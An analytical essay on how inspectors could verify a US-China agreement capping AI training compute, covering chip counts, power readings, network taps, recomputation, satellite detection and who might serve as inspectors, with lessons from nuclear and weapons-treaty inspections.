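In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iranian officials accused the agency of bias and of helping the attackers. Part of their complaint has a factual basis, since the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties the day before Israel attacked. But Iran has not published verifiable evidence that inspectors passed on targeting information. The attackers also had other sources, since the main sites had been public knowledge for years and Western intelligence services had discovered the underground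 plant at Fordow before Iran declared it to the agency.

Military planners, however, could learn from the inspections without any spying. The IAEA's regular reports to its members gave the number and type of centrifuges at each plant and the amount of enriched uranium Iran held. Coe and Vaynman had considered inspections of Iran's civil nuclear plants a low risk to Iran's security, unlike inspections of its military bases. That judgement looks too optimistic after the 2025 strikes, which hit the kind of plants that inspectors had been allowed to see.

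Iran has since been bargaining over access to the damaged sites. *Iran Rejects Nuclear Inspections After US-Israeli Strikes* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying in June that no framework for such inspections existed. *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reports that in August the country's atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime. At the end of November he was still refusing inspections and wanted the IAEA to condemn the strikes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). A bombed country has good reason to worry about who will see the damage, but it would give the same reason if it wanted to hide what had survived.

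### Trade secrets and biological weapons

Companies worry more that inspections will reveal their secrets to competitors than that they will help an enemy choose bombing targets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

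Drug and biotechnology companies had serious reasons to object to inspection. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors may have to look closely at how a company uses it. Production records show how much a process yields, which a competitor would like to know. Losing a sample may be worse, because it can contain the living microbe that a company has spent years improving, and whoever takes it can grow more. Copied model weights pose a similar problem for AI companies. A visit could also hurt a company's reputation by suggesting that it was making weapons.

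Inspections of industry are still possible, however. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and OPCW inspectors have visited thousands of commercial plants. Hosts can use managed access to hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Biology is harder, mainly because what an inspector needs to test may itself be the secret.

Trade secrets were only one of the disputes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists biodefence and export controls. Governments had their own secrets in biodefence laboratories, so industry's objections were convenient for them. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a weapon from civilian equipment and how closely the two are mixed. Unlike a missile silo, a fermenter used for weapons is hard to tell from a civilian one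 and is closely mixed in with civilian industry.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists using earthquake monitors could not always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken, and each visit would also give them an opportunity to spy.

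Both numbers were political judgements of how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from the science. If the instruments left, say, a hypothetical 70 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them about a 4 per cent chance of reaching the site of one secret test, and seven visits a 10 per cent chance. Good intelligence would improve those chances, but neither number of visits could have offered certainty.

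Besides the gap of four visits, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors.

Opponents of a full ban could always find another reason to doubt that cheating would be detected. They pointed out, for example, that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out weaker shocks. This was true, but a cheat would have had to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide other signs of the work. Daley, citing the historian Nancy Gallagher, writes that instruments can measure the remaining risk, but politicians decide whether to accept it.

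### Can better analysis make inspection harder to accept?

Daley mainly argues that AI makes this old problem worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every AI training run above a certain size. A joint technical body would check records of chip use and ask for a visit if something looked wrong. It might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

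Better analysis helps the inspectors find an undeclared run in such data, but it also helps a rival learn things the data were never meant to show. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the rival combines them with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and research papers. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them again in a few years with better AI.

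Daley expects this to set off a cycle. The host fears what others will infer from its data, so it hands over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more data, which makes the host more afraid.

The earlier invented numbers show when this would happen. After the two sides had halved the leakage, any x from 0.36 to 0.6 was acceptable. Suppose better analysis raises the chance of detection by a fifth, to 1.2 × √x, but doubles the leakage, from x/2 to x. The inspecting state now needs an x of only 0.25, but the host will not go above 0.3. A deal is still possible, but the width of the acceptable range has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.05. If the leakage triples instead, the host will not go above 0.2 and no deal is possible. If the leakage rises by less than a fifth, the range grows. Better analysis can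 therefore help or harm, depending on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either for a real AI agreement.

There is also reason to think Daley overstates the harm. A rival can analyse satellite pictures and job advertisements whether or not a treaty exists, and refusing inspectors does not protect the secrets it can work out this way. Only the extra information from inspections should count against a deal. That extra may still be large, because precise figures from inside a data centre can confirm what was previously a guess.

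Daley proposes "filterable" inspection systems, in which the data that answers the inspectors' question can be separated from everything else and the host can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Experts from both sides would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers. They would also test claims about possible ways to cheat before a treaty is proposed, so that opponents could not raise a new technical objection whenever agreement came near. Scientists spent two decades on similar joint work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is far too slow for AI. Daley admits that filtering is only conjectured to work against a determined state. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, but a government that expects to gain a lasting lead by winning the race might not.

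## What could an inspector check at an AI data centre, and what would be exposed?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer declares the run and an agreed body tests the model. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips fairly easily, but it would be harder to find out what the chips had been doing, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. The best evidence is the code, data and model weights that the host most wants to protect.

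### What the inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, break this task into parts. For the 10^26 rule, inspectors would need to confirm that:

- each declared job is what the developer says it is;
- the declared models have passed the required tests;
- the known data centres have done no other large jobs;
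- nobody has left a large data centre or collection of chips out of the declarations.

A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden site only 30 per cent of the time, a careful cheat will hide a site, and the whole system will catch that cheat only about 30 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of verification, each a separate source of evidence that could in principle cover every part of the task:

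| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | The inspecting state may not trust whoever made the chips |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record what passes between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signs of activity | The readings are imprecise |
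| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a breach | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could begin soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They consider building plans, cameras and satellite images useful supplements, but not sufficient on their own for any part of the task.

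### Counting the chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the steps of an inspection. They wrote for the American agency that enforces export controls, which wants to know whether chips sold abroad are still where they should be. The operator first sends its inventory, the chips' serial numbers, delivery records and a map of the server racks. Inspectors compare these with sales records, check a random sample of chips by hand, take photographs and report any discrepancies. The visit is much less useful without an independent record of which chips should be there.

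Inspectors do not have to open every rack. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks, and ten of them do not match the declaration. If inspectors check 100 at random, each altered rack has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping, so:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − 100/1,000)^10 ≈ 65 per cent

They must check about 260 racks to reach 95 per cent, by the formula that the IAEA uses for nuclear stores. At half an hour a rack, one team would need 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. Three visits, each checking 100 freshly chosen racks, would reach 96 per cent if the altered racks stayed altered throughout. As in a nuclear store, a larger fraud is easier to find, which helps inspectors because a cheat needs many racks for a very large training run.

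Even a 65 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a standard condition from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. At 65 per cent, the loss has to be just over one and a half times the gain. A loss that large may be hard to impose if cheating could bring a lasting lead in AI.

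These figures also depend on inspectors recognising every altered rack they check. If they recognised only half, checking 100 racks would give them about a 40 per cent chance of finding one. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the indictment alleges that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and confirm the identity of their guides, as well as reading labels.

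A chip count shows a rival how much computing power a company has, but it doesn't reveal weights, training methods or customers' data. A rack map could help a saboteur. Baker and colleagues consider lists of who owns which chips much less sensitive than records of how the owners use them. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Physical inspection is also the method that could be used soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research.

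Governments could also check chips without entering the building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips are still in the country. This should not disrupt a data centre much. Staff at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced chips already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults.

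Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place:

greatest possible distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server within 5 milliseconds should be no more than about 500 kilometres from it. Researchers have built a basic version of this location check for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover American chips in the United States and chips made in China, and Beijing would be unlikely to rely on servers run by Nvidia.

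### Plans, seals and cameras

Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres against their building plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, because a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Governments already know how to do this, and it works best on new buildings. The plans would show inspectors where to look, but they would also show the power supply, cooling and entrances, which an attacker could use to shut the site down.

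Between visits, cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved chips out or tampered with the inspectors' equipment, but not what the chips are computing. A badly placed camera might record a screen, a password or the guards' routine. Data centres already use security cameras, and the IAEA has cameras that show signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video checks as moderately effective, but less so than in-person visits, partly because AI can now produce convincing fake video.

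Cankaya's working paper separates what inspectors must watch all the time from what they can check occasionally. Continuous monitoring would cover people entering and leaving, the devices they touch, the inspectors' own cables, the outer perimeter, and any unusual radio signals or sounds. The radio and sound sensors would send the inspecting side only an alarm. Inspectors could check seals and simple components by random sample. The paper assumes that neither side will ever fully trust a computer chip made by the other, however carefully inspectors examine it.

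### Power readings and missing computing time

Inspectors can count a site's chips to work out the most computing it can do. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the available computing time, little is left for a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose using sensors, especially power meters, to make this comparison. An undeclared job would either raise power use above what the declared work needs or make the declared work seem oddly slow.

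The error in the readings limits what this method can prove. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, a site with 100,000 chips does about 10^26 operations in 30 days, the amount in the rule. If inspectors can measure the work to within 10 per cent, up to 10^25 operations a month could go unexplained. A secret run at that pace would take about ten months to reach 10^26. The readings would therefore help somewhat with this rule, but hardly at all with a limit of 10^25, which a secret run could reach in one month.

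Power readings can show a rival when a company starts a large training run, how long it lasts and how efficiently the company uses its chips, though they do not contain model weights or customers' messages. This is the kind of inference that worries Daley. Less frequent readings would reveal less, but inspectors could more easily miss a short job. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but researchers do not yet have a complete method for turning their readings into a reliable account of computing when the operator may be cheating.

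### Devices on the cables

A network tap is a device that copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, explains what inspectors could see at different places:

- Cables to the outside world carry users' requests, the model's answers and instructions from staff.
- Cables to storage carry training data and saved weights.
- Cables between chips carry the intermediate results that let thousands of chips work on one model.

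Taps on the outside cables would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Taps on the inside cables would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to record a random sample because there is so much traffic. Short copper cables are harder to tap than optical fibre, and Cankaya expects the equipment for tapping them to take at least a year to reach production.

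The raw traffic contains nearly everything a company would want to hide, so the inspectors should not receive it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sends them only hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can practically work back from it to a long secret message. The check would go like this:

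1. The device makes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves the data centre, and sends the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data.
2. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator puts the matching data into a secure checking facility. If the data does not produce the same hash, the operator has changed or lost it.
4. The facility checks whether the declared job would have produced this data, and reports only the result.

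The sampling works well even with very heavy traffic. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false one about 96 per cent of the time, whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion. The formula is the same as for finding overloaded missiles.

The design also avoids the main problem with information barriers, which is that both sides must trust the same machine. A simple optical part splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can see everything the inspectors receive and check it independently. The device covers only data crossing the site boundary. It would not stop a secret training run inside, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out through the cables. Guards and searches would have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and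 expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could check whether a declared training run is genuine by repeating small parts of it. Developers save copies of the weights during training. A second computer that starts from one copy and runs the declared code on the next batch of data should produce nearly the same weights as the next saved copy. Inspectors would choose the parts at random, so the developer could not just prepare a few convincing ones in advance. They could also use the second computer to run the required safety tests on the model.

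This check would reveal the most if anything went wrong, because weights, code and sometimes customers' data would all have to enter the machine. Baker and colleagues propose a computer that both sides help secure. The inspecting side would supply and guard the equipment so that it can trust the results. The host would control the surrounding room, watch the operators and limit what information can leave, ideally to a yes or no.

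A simple yes or no may not explain a strange result, however. Human inspectors could investigate further if they saw more, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since operators could erase an AI inspector's memory. Both governments would first have to trust the AI.

Checks could also raise false alarms, because a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software can cause a mismatch. In Cankaya's working paper, inspectors would screen millions of jobs a day. If one check in 100,000 failed by accident, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms. The two governments would need to agree on how to investigate these without constantly accusing each other or dismissing a real breach as a fault.

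### Chips that record their own work

AI chips could keep signed records of the programs they run, which would give inspectors more direct evidence than any outside instrument. Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used this to test a model confidentially in a trial with the developer Anthropic and the software group OpenMined.

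Such features are useful between companies that broadly trust the chip's maker. Rival states cannot assume that trust, and the features often have flaws. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in these technologies in its own and AMD's chips. Some flaws are in the hardware and cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Rival states would therefore probably have to wait for a new generation of chips before relying on these features, and outsiders would have to be able to examine how those chips were designed and made.

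### Asking the staff

Hundreds of people work on a leading AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could ask engineers which jobs they had worked on and compare the answers with the declarations. A whistleblower programme would give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, so that no one had to attract attention by asking for one.

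Interviews need no new technology and could begin immediately. They could also uncover attempts to make the instruments give false readings, because inspectors could question the people involved. But an engineer could accidentally reveal a training method, and inspectors could not be made to forget it, so the two sides would have to agree on a narrow list of questions beforehand.

It is hard to say how well interviews would work. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a few people it trusted and watch them closely. Fewer people are also involved as AI takes over more programming and research. Some would still have to run the buildings and direct the work, but interviews will probably provide weaker evidence as the systems become more powerful.

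### What researchers tried in 2026

Two companies have begun turning designs into working equipment. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

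The other company, Lucid Computing, is installing equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, at a research institute that runs ordinary jobs on them. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how the equipment will check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. One aim is to estimate how much computing the chips do from their power use, with an error of no more than 10 per cent. An independent team at the institute plans attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the results even if the system fails.

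That arrangement makes Lucid's trial more useful than a demonstration run by the builder alone. But a site with 100,000 chips has more than 6,000 times as many as the trial used, and Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to expand the system to that size. The company also says its equipment is not ready for a treaty.

According to a progress review by Amodo, cited by Lucid, the mathematical methods for repeating and comparing AI work have advanced considerably, but several practical matters are "not on track". These include the security of the checking computers, proof that the taps are installed correctly, and physical security and audits. Organised attempts to break the systems for repeating work had not started. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed many of these methods at a meeting in the United States, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

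*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, argued that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The technology still seems achievable in that time. But so far mainly small teams have worked on it, using a few racks, and inspectors would depend most on the practical matters that Amodo rated poorly.

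### Harder to check than uranium, but easier to find

Inspectors need records made while an AI data centre's chips are working, and cannot rely on a visit afterwards. An operator can switch chips from answering customers to training a new model in minutes, much faster than a nuclear plant can change use, and the training leaves no particles for a later inspector to collect. Checking how much is left can reveal missing uranium but not a copied model, because copying the weights leaves the original untouched.

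The equipment is easier to monitor than the software. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that these buildings and their power sources are plainly visible. As Belfield noted, the small number of chip suppliers would also help inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

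Inspectors would have many chips to search for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days.

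### Small and scattered sites

Satellites can usually find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, a program that examined satellite pictures recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a state might be able to hide even a larger site.

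Whether a small site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run would take about this long:

| Limit on a training run | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10^25 operations | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10^26 operations | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
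| 10^27 operations | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites would help enforce a limit of 10^26, because a site small enough to escape them would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. They would be little use with the limit of 10^24 proposed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A limit meant to stop a particular danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, a trend that also worried Belfield, and each reduction would make it possible for smaller sites to exceed the limit.

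Several sites can also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might do this, and concluded that inspectors should track chips instead of looking mainly for large buildings. They also proposed limiting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections with one another but only a slow one to the outside. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a model. The limit would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

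Researchers have also begun to study more unusual hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether underwater sites could support large training runs and whether their heat, sound or appearance would give them away. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience building underwater data centres, so a government that tried to build one would create more potential witnesses.

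### Military work in the same building

A data centre that trains commercial models may also be used to analyse intelligence or plan military operations, sometimes on the same chips. In that case, even an inspector who came only to count chips would be close to secret work. Power readings could show when the armed forces were unusually busy, and network taps could record whom the site communicated with.

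Governments could move military work to separate buildings and exempt those from inspection, much as the Euratom Treaty exempts material for defence. A large exemption would defeat the purpose, because an exempt site with 100,000 chips could break the 10^26 limit in a month. A small one would be safer, since 1,000 chips would need about eight years. Any cap on exempt chips would have to apply to a country's total, because separate sites can work on the same job. Inspectors would also have to count the chips entering exempt buildings, perhaps at the gate, as American inspectors did with missiles at Votkinsk.

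If the military work stayed where it was, the host might accept chip counts and limits on connection speeds, which do not require anyone to read the programs. It would be much less likely to let secret military software into a jointly secured computer. The inspectors could then say how much computing the military part of the site could do, but not what it had done.

An agreement could instead target military AI directly. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a system that would track how much computing each country uses for military AI, roughly as inspectors track nuclear material. Inspectors would need to tell military computing from civilian computing, which is difficult because the same model can summarise both a company's emails and intercepted messages. A limit on all large training runs would avoid this problem, but only if governments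 let inspectors count the military's chips too.

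## Which inspectors could the leading AI states accept?

The United States and China would probably each insist on sending their own inspectors to count the chips held by the other's military, since neither would want to rely on a third party for its security. Other countries would then depend on two rivals to report each other's breaches. Inspectors from excluded states or a common institution could reduce that dependence, but more people would then know about the sites, and the United States or China might refuse to admit these inspectors.

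### How the candidates compare

No agreement has yet put foreign inspectors into a frontier AI data centre, so the comparison below is a judgement based mainly on how inspectors have behaved at nuclear, chemical and missile sites.

| | Rival's inspectors | Rotating team | Common institution's staff | Excluded states' inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High | Depends on the list, and newcomers must learn each site | Grows over the years | Uneven |
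| Motive to find cheating | Strong, unless both sides want to cheat | Mixed | Professional pride, with no national stake | Strong |
| Motive to steal | Strong for military secrets, weaker for similar technology | Varies by member | Low for the institution, but staff may have other loyalties | Strong for the technology itself |
| Exposure to pressure | Low | Spread over many people | Through budgets and appointments | High for states that need chips or protection |
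| Ability to get a response | High | Depends on who receives the report | Depends on its legal powers | Low for most |

### Rivals have the skill and the motive

An inspector who reads training code needs to know how developers build frontier models, and few people do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the work. All six developers whose staff they counted are American or Chinese, so the United States and China could staff inspections of each other more easily than anyone else could.

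Inspectors from a rival state would have the strongest reason to look hard, because a secret training run in one country would threaten the other first. A rival can also respond to a breach without anyone's permission by resuming its own training, tightening export controls or leaving the agreement.

The usual objection to rival inspectors is that they could spy. A company that trails by a few months would save a few months by copying its competitor's training method, but knowing which data centres the armed forces rely on could be useful for years. Between countries at a similar level, rival inspectors are therefore a greater danger around military work than around commercial models. If one side pulled far ahead, the other would have much more to copy.

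Rivals may also keep quiet about what they find. If American inspectors discovered that a Chinese company had gone slightly over the limit, Washington might say nothing to save the agreement, or because an American company wanted to exceed the limit too. Under New START, neither government could publish its inspectors' findings without the other's consent. That rule protected military secrets, but a similar rule in an AI agreement could also hide a deal between the two leading states to overlook each other's violations.

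Such a bargain would probably cover only small breaches. A government that ignored a rival's secret run would be risking its own security if the run might give the rival a lasting lead. Collusion is more likely over things both leading states want, such as a generous exemption for military data centres.

### What could excluded states add?

Inspectors from excluded states would have good reason to expose a bargain like that, because their countries would share the dangers of larger training runs without getting most of the advantages. They could help even if they were less skilled than the rival's inspectors. Suppose the rival notices 80 per cent of breaches but reports only 60 per cent of those, while outsiders notice 40 per cent and report 90 per cent of those. The rival alone would then bring 48 per cent of breaches to light, and the outsiders alone 36 per cent. If the two groups worked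 independently, the combined figure would be:

1 − (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 67 per cent

These numbers are invented. The gain would shrink if both groups missed the same things, and it would disappear if the outsiders were guests on the rival's team and saw only what the rival chose to show them.

Some excluded states have relevant experts. Belfield lists Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy among the members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also have companies essential to the AI chip industry. But most of these places have close ties to the United States, and China would have reason to see their inspectors as helping the United States. Countries that both leading states consider neutral may have fewer specialists.

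Many states also depend on the countries they would be inspecting. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, import large numbers of advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to such chips, including access through computing power rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that hosts such data centres might hesitate to accuse an American company of cheating, and one that relies on Chinese trade or loans would face the same problem with China.

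Excluded states also have more to gain from theft than a rival of similar ability. Running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training one, so stolen weights could give a small country a technology it could never have afforded to build. A host could reasonably let inspectors from these states count chips, check seals and see the yes-or-no results of tests, but keep them away from code and weights. The inspectors would then know less about how the chips had been used, which is the harder part to inspect.

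Most excluded states could do little about a breach except make it public. The few that control part of the chip supply could do more. The Netherlands, for instance, could stop exports of the machines that print the finest circuits. But that would hurt a leading state only slowly, because it would still have the chips it had already installed.

### Drawing a team by lot

A rotating team could combine people from all these groups. Suppose 30 inspectors are on the list, and three of them secretly work for a rival of the host. Each visit needs four people, drawn at random. The number of possible teams of four is 27,405, and 17,550 of those contain none of the three spies, so:

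chance that a team includes at least one spy = 1 − 17,550 ÷ 27,405 ≈ 36 per cent

If the organisers draw a new team for each of ten visits, the chance that at least one spy gets in at some point is:

1 − 0.64^10 ≈ 99 per cent

A permanent team looks safer by this measure. If the organisers draw four people once and send them on all ten visits, there is a 64 per cent chance that no spy ever enters the site. But if a spy is drawn, that person goes on every visit. Rotation makes it almost certain that a spy will enter at some point, though each spy's access is brief. On average, spies are present at 3.6 of the ten visits under either system.

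Which of these is worse depends on the secret. A spy may need only one visit to photograph the guard posts or copy a file. Working out how a company runs its experiments takes longer, so a spy who visits once or twice may learn little about this. Rotation also exposes the site to many more honest inspectors. After ten random draws, about 23 of the 30 inspectors will have been there, compared with four under a permanent team, and any of them could later talk or change employers.

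Rotation makes it hard for the host to secure a clean report by bribery or threats. With a permanent team, the host has to corrupt four people whose names it knows. If each team of four is drawn at random from the 30 inspectors, even a host that controlled ten of them would control the whole team less than 1 per cent of the time. A single bribed member could still warn the host of an unannounced visit, so the organisers would have to tell the team its destination as late as possible.

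Organisers can reduce the exposure by limiting what each member sees. If only one of the four, chosen by lot, enters the room where the code is checked, the chance of admitting a spy is 10 per cent per visit, and the chance of admitting at least one over ten visits is 65 per cent. That is still too high for model weights. It might be better to rotate the people who count chips and check seals, and leave the code to a small, stable group whom both governments have investigated thoroughly.

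The host will probably also demand the right to strike names from the list. If it removed one of the three spies, the risk per visit would fall from 36 to 26 per cent. But it could also use this right to remove the most capable inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's.

### Who would inspect under the current proposals?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give most of the inspecting to the two leading states, the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start only after on-site inspectors representing both countries had approved it in writing. Either country could refuse approval, and the inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, and could place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell from banned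 research.

This gives the leaders power over everyone else as well as over each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week. A university in Brazil or India that wanted to train a modest model would therefore need permission from the inspectors of two foreign governments. Visiting every site with that much computing power would also take a great many inspectors.

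The draft adds a common inspectorate, called the Coalition Technical Body, to keep a register of chips, review training code and test models. Its independence would be limited because the United States and China would fund it and appoint its director, whom they could recall, and each could veto its decisions. All states would have to update their entries in the chip register at least every 90 days, and the body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

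That last rule gives up one of the main benefits of a common inspectorate, which is that its staff can examine a secret without showing it to the rival. To protect the models, Scher and colleagues would bar officials from accessing any model their country had not trained unless its owner agreed, though the officials might learn which tests the technical body had run and see a summary of the results. However, developers would have to give the technical body saved copies of their models on request, so negotiators would need to make clear that the duty to share everything did not cover those copies.

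Any member could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours and a limit of 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no such veto. Under their proposal, the inspected state could also reject members of the team. In practice, the two countries would rely on their own intelligence services and on the threat to leave the agreement if the other side refused too often. A smaller country that suspected either of them would have no such fallback.

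Belfield prefers an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin with common standards and checks on what companies publish, then move to remote monitoring. Its own staff would try out audits at the largest data centres only in the last of five phases, perhaps by examining randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. Belfield considers this a distant goal, noting that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree its standard inspection rules. Belfield also discusses an alternative body that would certify each country's own regulators and leave companies' sites to them. That would be less intrusive, but each leading state would have to trust the other's officials.

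Belfield also expected an AI agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of Chinese spying. Such an agency could reassure the allies about American companies and the US government about allied ones. It would not reassure anyone about China, and the Chinese government would have little reason to believe its reports on American sites.

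Shih and colleagues divide verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and want the United States and China to develop methods that both trust. They think public authorities and companies will have to help find arrangements that both sides can accept. Proofs and monitored equipment could reduce how much any inspector has to see, which might make several of the candidate inspectors more acceptable, but someone would still have to confirm that the equipment was genuine.

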